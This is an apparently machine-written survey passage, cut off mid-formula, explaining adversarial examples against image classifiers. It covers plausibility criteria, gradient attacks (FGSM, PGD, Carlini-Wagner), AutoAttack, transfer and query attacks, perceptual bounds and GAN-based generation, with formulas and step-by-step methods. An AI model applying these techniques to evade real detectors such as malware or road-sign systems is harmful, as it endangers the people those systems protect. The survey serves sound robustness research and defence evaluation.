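# Adversarial Examples and the Plausibility of Generated Attack Inputs

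## What is an adversarial example, and what makes one plausible?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer where a careful person would give the right one. A well-known case is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a road-sign model labels as a speed limit sign. Others include spam that a filter lets through and a malicious PDF file that a virus detector passes as harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls such attacks evasion in its vocabulary for the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and from attacks that extract private information.

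An attacker's input has to fool the model, and it has to be something that could reach the model. It may also have to get past people. Plausibility is the degree to which an input could pass as genuine.

### Classifiers, gradients and attackers

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), computes a score for every label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which may number in the millions. Training adjusts these parameters on many labelled examples to reduce the loss, a single number that is low when the correct label has a high score and high when it does not. To decide which way to adjust each parameter, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly.

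An attacker can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, holding the model's parameters fixed. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Slightly changing thousands of pixels at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, can change the model's answer.

This calculation requires the model's parameters, which a white-box attacker knows. A black-box attacker can only query the target model or guess at it. Biggio and Roli (2017) caution in their survey *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows its purpose and must have some idea of which features of a program it examines, because changing anything else would have no effect. A black-box attacker often trains a substitute model, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency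 of an input made against one model to fool another.

Some attacks use a generative model, which learns from many real examples to produce new ones that resemble them. The model makes each output from a list of numbers called a latent vector, so an attacker can search over latent vectors instead of altering pixels one by one.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Research on evasion predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that add up a weight for each word in a message. Spammers could defeat these filters with a few well-chosen changes that kept the message readable, such as misspelling words typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate mail.

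Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, that attacks also work against more complex, nonlinear models, which some researchers had still hoped would resist. They attacked detectors that count keywords in PDF files, following the gradient to lower the score for "malicious" step by step. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so they only added keywords, and they capped the number of additions. In some runs they also rewarded files that resembled legitimate ones, because an attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable for files unlike any genuine ones. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only a substitute detector, trained on 100 files.

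Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from another side. They wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they sought the change $r$ that would

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

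Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. The changes Szegedy and colleagues found were almost invisible, although they had expected to see changes to the object or its background. They named the resulting images "adversarial examples".

In their experiments on handwritten digits, small adversarial changes did more damage than much larger random noise. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. The adversarial examples also transferred to other models, though unevenly, causing error rates from 2% to 87% depending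 on the pair of models.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and smallness came to seem part of the definition. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. The smallest change that causes an error is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and does better to make the model's error as confident as circumstances allow.

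### The four parts of plausibility

A small change is useful to an attacker mainly because it tends to keep the input looking genuine and preserve its meaning. An input can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose an attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of a stop sign and wants a car's sign classifier to label it as something else.

Closeness is how little the input differs from a genuine original. Researchers usually measure the difference with a norm, a formula that turns a whole set of pixel changes into one number. Besides the $L_2$ norm in the formula above, the common choices are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any pixel value, and $L_0$, the number of values changed. A norm-bounded attack must keep the norm below a fixed limit, $\varepsilon$. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, describe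 a newly manufactured stop sign, perhaps smaller or in a different font, that fails only on closeness. It looks like a real sign, people read it as a stop sign, and a workshop can make it. A much smaller change is enough to fail. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a picture slightly produces a large distance, though people barely notice the rotation.

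Realism is how well an input fits the distribution of genuine data, whether or not it was made by altering an existing input. A neat grid of tiny fluorescent squares stuck across a stop sign would be unrealistic. The squares would cover few pixels, drivers would still read "stop", and anyone could print them, but real signs do not look like that, and a road crew might well remove the squares. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, avoided this problem by shaping their stickers to resemble graffiti, which people expect on road signs and overlook. The black and white stickers, placed on a real stop sign, made a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

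Label preservation means that people still give the input the label that the attacker claims is true. A distant sign in a photograph may cover only a few dozen pixels, and repainting those could turn it into a yield sign. The new picture is close to the old one, looks genuine and shows something that could exist, but "yield" is now the right answer, so a model that gives it has made no error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did the same with real test data, turning a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit within which researchers had been certifying models as robust. People changed their label for 88% of these images.

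Feasibility means that the input obeys the rules of its domain and could exist. The same input can be feasible for one attacker and not for another. For example, faint noise spread over a whole photograph of a stop sign, including the sky and trees, leaves the picture close to the original, natural-looking and still clearly a stop sign. An attacker who can give the image file directly to the classifier can use it, but Eykholt and colleagues explain why an attacker at the roadside cannot. Nobody can repaint the background, which also changes as the car moves. A camera may not register such faint changes, and a printer may not reproduce the colours.

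Terms vary between papers. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), which is mainly about software, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean something close to realism alone. A person who inspects the object must believe that it is a valid member of its kind. They separately list the changes the attacker can make, the behaviour of the original that must survive, and the routine processing the attack must withstand, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

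### Formal definitions

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, a paper on generating adversarial images that resemble a model's everyday mistakes, sort adversarial samples into three classes. Let $\mathcal{I}_U$ be all the images that the classifier $f$ accepts, and $\mathcal{I}_N$ the natural images among them. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be an oracle, an imaginary perfect human who gives every image its true label. The classes are then:

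- unconstrained: $\mathcal{A}_U=\{x\in\mathcal{I}_U : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$, any accepted image that the model gets wrong;
- constrained: $\mathcal{A}_C=\{x+\delta\in\mathcal{I}_U : x\in\mathcal{I}_N,\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta)\neq\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\}$, any such image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural one;
- natural: $\mathcal{A}_N=\{x\in\mathcal{I}_N : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}$, any natural image that the model gets wrong as it stands.

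Each class contains the one listed after it, so $\mathcal{A}_N\subseteq\mathcal{A}_C\subseteq\mathcal{A}_U$. A constrained sample is an accepted image with a wrong answer, which is all $\mathcal{A}_U$ requires. A natural sample is itself a natural image, at distance zero from itself, so it meets the conditions for $\mathcal{A}_C$ with $\delta=0$. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already counted misclassified clean images as adversarial examples with zero perturbation.

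That inner link depends on which definition is used. Song et al. and Tramèr et al. both require the model to classify the original correctly before the attacker changes it. A photograph that the model already misclassifies therefore cannot serve as its own original, and it belongs to the constrained class only if a different, correctly classified picture lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. Natural samples are also an odd fit because nobody made them to deceive, though an attacker can still search for them.

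The formula for $\mathcal{A}_U$ also does not require images to be realistic. Read literally, it means the oracle must label every accepted image, even static. Song and colleagues avoid this by limiting the oracle to images that look realistic to people. Tramèr and colleagues instead let the oracle return a "garbage" verdict.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, wanted a definition that they could test on human participants. They start from an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the model gives. The attacker turns it into $x'$ by some transformation that no norm on the pixels defines, such as recolouring a wall. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

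1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. Attack success: the model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people do.
3. $\Delta$-imperceptibility: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]|\le\Delta$, where $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified an image looks. On average, altered images may look at most $\Delta$ more or less modified than originals. Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ at 0.2.

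Semantic preservation excludes the distant stop sign that became a yield sign. Attack success excludes a recoloured stop sign that the model still labels correctly, and imperceptibility excludes the fluorescent squares. The starting assumptions are also needed. Without them, an attacker could report a success by submitting an unchanged image that the model already got wrong, or by pushing the model from one defensible label to the other on a picture of a bird on a bicycle.

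Imperceptibility here depends on how an altered image compares with the source of the originals, not on its photographic quality. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, contains many that are old, badly lit or low in resolution, so an altered image with the same flaws can pass. An altered cartoon can also pass if the originals were cartoons.

The two papers use the similar terms "unconstrained" and "unrestricted" for quite different ranges of inputs. In every row of the table, we assume that the model gives a wrong label and that people agree on the right one.

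| Input | Natural (Collins and colleagues) | Constrained (Collins and colleagues) | Unconstrained (Collins and colleagues) | Unrestricted (Fazlija and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Photograph with noise limited to $\varepsilon$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Photograph recoloured well beyond $\varepsilon$ | no | no | yes | yes, if it looks no more modified than the originals |
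| Image generated from scratch | no | no | yes | no, as it has no original |

Neither definition covers feasibility in the physical world. A recoloured sky can satisfy both.

### Who decides the true label

Each of these definitions relies on a judge, either the oracle or a group of human raters. The model's answer counts as an error only if it differs from a label that comes from somewhere else. Szegedy and colleagues needed no judge in their formula because they reused the original image's label, assuming that a tiny change could not alter it. Norm-bounded research can run automatically for the same reason. The 3 that became a 5 shows that this assumption can fail at commonly used perturbation limits.

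Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of distance between images is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place two images with the same true label nearer to each other than two images with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any new image correctly, because the nearest example would always have the same label.

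A second model may make the same mistake as the target, a problem called transfer, so researchers ask people to judge the images instead. Song and colleagues showed each generated digit to five paid online workers and took the majority vote. The workers could also answer that the image was not a legitimate digit. On ordinary digits, these votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time. On images made to fool one defended model, the workers confirmed the intended label for 96.8% of those meant as an 8, but only 48.3% of those meant as a 1. A program that only compared the model's output with the intended label would have counted all of these images as successful attacks.

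*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a public contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed one or the other. Because people had to look at each submission, the organisers planned to accept at most ten a day from each team.

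## How do gradient methods find small changes that fool a model?

A norm-bounded attacker tries to find the image with the highest loss among all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of a genuine one. Trying them all is impossible. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, and just moving each one up or down by a fixed amount gives $2^{150{,}528}$ candidates. The gradient makes the search practical because it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model to compute how a small change to each number would affect the loss.

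### The fast gradient sign method

Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $g=\nabla_x J$ be its gradient with respect to the image. For a small change $\eta$,

$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible but may change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. Each term can be settled separately. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_i=+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, $-\varepsilon$. Either way the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, so the best change is

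$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the sign of each $g_i$, so a pixel value with little influence moves as far as one with a lot. The $L_\infty$ bound allows this because it limits only the largest change in any pixel value.

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example starts with a photograph that an image network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces these figures. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger change of 0.25. One network then misclassified 89.4% of the images,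 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is $w^\top x+b$: each input times its weight, added up, plus a constant. A change $\eta$ moves the score by $w^\top\eta$. If every $\eta_i$ has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ the number of inputs. Take a photograph with 150,528 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a change of 2/255 per input, which is two brightness levels out of 255:

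$$\varepsilon m n=\tfrac{2}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\approx 1.18 .$$

Now give each change a random sign instead. About half the terms push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. If the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical movement (the standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}=\tfrac{2}{255}\times 0.001\times 388\approx 0.003 .$$

Both changes alter every input by the same amount, so they are the same size in every norm, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect on the score. Random signs would move the score by 1.18 only if each input changed by about three times the full range from black to white.

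Suppose a positive score means "panda" and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. The model assigns a photograph with a score of 0.5 a 62% probability of being a panda. The random change barely affects this probability. The aligned change, made in the opposite direction, lowers the score to −0.68 and the probability to 34%, so the model no longer classifies the photograph as a panda.

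The ratio between the two effects is $\sqrt{n}$, whatever the size of the weights. For a greyscale digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, it is only 28. In an image with many inputs, almost all directions of change are nearly at right angles to the weights, so a random change rarely follows a harmful direction. The gradient gives the attacker the harmful direction. This is why the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to digits did much less damage than their far smaller adversarial changes.

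Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The evidence on this is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. It concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the score of the wrong label changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold if the slope changes only a little at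 each border between regions, because small changes can add up even in a network that is only roughly linear.

### Projected gradient descent

Where the loss does curve, a single long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many short steps instead, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

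$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the length of a step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back inside the limits. (The attack climbs the loss. It "descends" only if the loss is given a minus sign.) It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
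3. Reset any pixel value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then, if time allows, start again from another random image and keep the best result.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the bound is 8 levels and each step is 2. If the run happens to start at 100 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image have by then reversed the sign of its gradient, the next step moves the pixel down to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have set the pixel to 108 or 92 in a single step.

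Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in small steps that raise the model's loss, so it may stop at a local maximum well below the highest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima, and described PGD as a universal "first-order adversary". They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. PGD also generates the training images for adversarial training.

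### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and makes the error as bad as possible. Carlini and Wagner turned this round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. Their $L_2$ attack solves

$$\text{minimise}\ \ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before it converts scores to probabilities. Suppose that the score is 9 for "panda" and 6 for "gibbon", the label the attacker wants. Then $f$ is 3, and it falls to 0 when "gibbon" draws level. With $\kappa=0$ there is nothing to gain beyond that point, and the search goes on only to shrink the change. With $\kappa=5$ it keeps pushing until "gibbon" leads by 5, which gives a larger change and a more confident error.

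The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack weighs misclassification against the size of the change. If $c$ is too low, the attack barely changes the image and fails to fool the model. If it is too high, size has almost no effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the attack repeatedly, using a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that worked. They wrote each pixel value as $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always stays between 0 and 1, and searched over $w_i$. They also rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels of a real image file, because rounding can undo changes this small.

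They tried seven versions of $f$, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained on. When a model is confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes. The gradient is then tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial one, so no single $c$ works for the whole search.

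In these comparisons, the new attacks used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps for each, while the fast gradient sign method takes a single step. They succeeded on every image even against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### AutoAttack as a standard test

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor, and researchers who test their own defence have little incentive to find out which. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step length and its use of cross-entropy. Somebody has to choose the step length, and it can be wrong for a given model. Cross-entropy fails when a model's scores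 are very large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the model's answers, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in and makes the model look robust.

Their version of PGD begins with long steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step length and resumes from the best image so far. They also proposed a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

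$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}} .$$

The numerator is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is negative as long as the model is right. The denominator is the gap between the highest score, $Z_{(1)}$, and the third-highest, $Z_{(3)}$, so multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: this PGD with cross-entropy, the same PGD with a version of the new loss aimed at particular wrong labels, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail, and the user has no settings to adjust. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points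 for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One digit-recognition model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero.

AutoAttack became a minimum test for new defences, as Croce and Hein had recommended. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence.

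### Attacks without the model's parameters

All these gradients require white-box access. A transfer attack computes gradients on a substitute model instead. The substitute need not be an exact copy, but both models must misclassify the image, so an image that barely fools the substitute is less likely to fool the target. Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ to make high-confidence examples on an undefended network, and these also fooled the distilled one. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than attacks with direct access. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 64% of the images correctly under transfer attacks and 46% under their strongest white-box attacks.

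A query attack submits images to the target model itself and reads the scores it returns. An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one input value slightly at a time, but for a photograph of ordinary size that would take over 150,000 queries per step. Square Attack uses random search instead. It proposes a random change within the bound, keeps it if the scores move toward a wrong answer, and tries again, up to 5,000 times in the AutoAttack version. Because it doesn't use gradients, it also works where a defence has made them unreliable. On one of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-based attack FAB left accuracy at 79%, while Square Attack cut it to 20%.

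### Features that people do not use

The worked example explains how a small change can have a large effect on one model, but not why the same change should fool another model with different weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that both models have learned the same real patterns in the data, which predict the label but which people do not notice.

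They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

The shape of a dog's ears might be both useful and robust. A faint texture common in photographs of dogs could be useful without being robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse it with a tiny change. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so a network will learn both kinds of feature.

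To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images, gave each a new label at random, and added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network classify it under that label. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible change might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

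In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call dogs cats and failed the test. The new network still scored 43.7%, which is hard to explain unless the noise contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on a dataset of this type made with a single network. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from that network, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

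The experiment shows that such features exist, but not that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. It argues that if they were as informative as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, whereas the 2019 data sets contain only features that supervised classifiers had picked out.

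The two kinds of feature may also be less distinct than their definitions imply. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with patterns people recognise, while others are accidents of the data set.

### Where the norm bound fails

These attacks use a norm bound because it is easy to compute and differentiate. As a stand-in for plausibility, it allows some implausible inputs and excludes some plausible ones.

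A limit on how much each pixel can change excludes changes that nobody would mind. Adding 20 brightness levels of red to every pixel makes a photograph look slightly warmer, but far exceeds a typical limit of 8. Turning the camera a little exceeds it by even more, because nearly every pixel then takes its value from a neighbour. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed an attacker only to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. Trying 775 combinations and keeping the worst reduced accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but it doesn't change what the object is.

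Gradients helped little when the attacker could only rotate and shift an image. The attacker had just three numbers to choose (an angle and two shifts), but the loss varied so irregularly with them that gradient ascent soon got stuck. Trial and error worked much better and needed only the model's outputs. Models that resisted norm-bounded changes did not necessarily resist rotations, and combining the two kinds of change did more damage than either alone.

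The bound also allows changes that alter the true label, as in the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, meaning that the model's answer stays the same even though the correct label has changed. They also wrote a program to make them automatically. For a given digit, it searched the training set for the most similar image with a different label, using small shifts and rotations to align the two. It then moved the digit towards that image as far as the bound allowed. People gave a different label from the original to 21% of the resulting images at a bound of 0.3 and to 37% at 0.4.

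For one of the tested models, a mathematical proof showed that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer on 87% of test digits. The proof was correct, but on the digits redrawn by hand, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time because it kept giving the original digit's label.

Choosing a better $\varepsilon$ does not solve this. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size $\varepsilon^*$. Some harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole digit, are larger. The shift may still fool a model that is robust only up to $\varepsilon^*$, but a model that is robust beyond $\varepsilon^*$ will classify the 5 as a 3. Photographs with small objects have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple. When they added random noise of exactly the same $L_2$ size to the original, the noise was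 imperceptible.

### Perceptual distance

An attacker can keep the idea of a bound and replace the norm with something closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, a distance that compares how an image network responds to two pictures. The network processes each picture in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, its activations. After rescaling so that no layer dominates, these form one long list $\phi(x)$, and the distance is

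$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Two pictures that differ by a slight blur can be far apart in pixels and close in $\phi$. In a study with online workers, Laidlaw and colleagues compared seven kinds of adversarial change and found that LPIPS matched the workers' judgements of how visible the changes were.

The new bound makes the attack harder to compute. Clipping each pixel no longer works, because the allowed region now has a complicated shape that depends on the network. One of their attacks gets round this with a penalty:

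$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \ \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the bound, so only the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ matters there. Outside the bound, the penalty grows with the distance, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result stays within the bound. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%. It also fooled models on images where pixel-bounded and warping attacks failed.

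Perceptual distance still measures closeness to an original, so it can't be used without one, and it rules out obvious changes even when they are harmless, such as a repainted car. It also misses any differences that the network computing it fails to detect, and that network may even be the one under attack. Tramèr and colleagues' proof that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier also applies to perceptual distance.

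### Searching over natural changes

Another approach drops the bound and limits the attacker to kinds of change that occur in the real world. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes a query attack that searches over written instructions instead of pixels. For each photograph, a language model that can read images proposes three edits: a new background, different weather or lighting, and a new material or colour. An image editor carries them out. The attack then queries the target model and scores each edit by how far the model's top wrong label is ahead of the right one.

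The language model receives the best-scoring edit and proposes more specific versions of it. The program also combines edits, keeping a combination only if it scores higher than its parts. For example, "in thick fog" might become "in thick fog and on wet asphalt". Once the target gives a wrong answer, the language model compares the edited picture with the original and rejects the edit if the main object has changed or the scene looks implausible.

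With at most 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight ImageNet classifiers, and successful runs took 6 to 14 queries on average. On Swin, a widely used network, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier query attack. That comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because the older methods mostly keep their changes within a norm bound and some need far more than 100 queries. The success rates were highest, at 95.9% and 97.7%, on the two models hardened with adversarial training.

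Pictures edited to fool Swin also fooled ten other models between 37% and 62% of the time. ColorFool, an older attack that only recolours parts of the picture, succeeded 10% to 46% of the time from the same starting point. When the edit instructions found on Swin were applied unchanged to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes, Swin misclassified 37% of them, though this figure includes any it would have misclassified without the edits.

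The method's main weakness is that an edit may change the correct label. If an edit moves a dog to a beach, "seashore" may be a fair answer. Song, Go and Jung handled the most obvious cases by counting an attack as a failure when the model answered with a class named in the instruction. For the rest, they relied on automatic measures of image quality and the assessment of the same language model that had proposed the edits. No human judges checked whether the images looked natural or still matched their labels.

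## How are generative adversarial networks used to make attacks?

An attacker who starts from a photograph has to limit how much it changes to keep it realistic, using a norm, a perceptual distance or a list of natural edits. Another way to keep the input realistic is to search a generative model's outputs for images that fool the target model. Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. "Adversarial" in the name refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to an attack.

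### The generator and the discriminator

The generator $G$ turns a random latent vector $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. In the original version, both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

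Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a generated one 0.2. The sum is then $\log 0.9+\log 0.8\approx-0.33$. If the generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance and gives both 0.5, the sum falls to $2\log 0.5\approx-1.39$.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors, usually from a normal distribution, and generate an image from each.
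2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these images from a batch of real ones more accurately.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator so that its images receive higher probabilities. The gradient passes back through the discriminator and shows how each pixel should change to look more real.

A conditional GAN also gives the generator a label, such as "7", to control what the image shows. An auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) adds a classifier that predicts the label of each image, and training rewards the generator when this prediction matches the requested label. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score, which makes training more stable.

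An attacker feeds the generator's output to the target model and backpropagates the target's loss through the image into the generator. The attacker can then use the gradient to adjust either the latent vector or the generator's parameters.

### Training a network to output perturbations

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept the idea of altering a real image. The generator in their method, AdvGAN, takes an image $x$ instead of a random vector and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. Adding the two gives the attack image. The generator's training minimises

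$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}},$$

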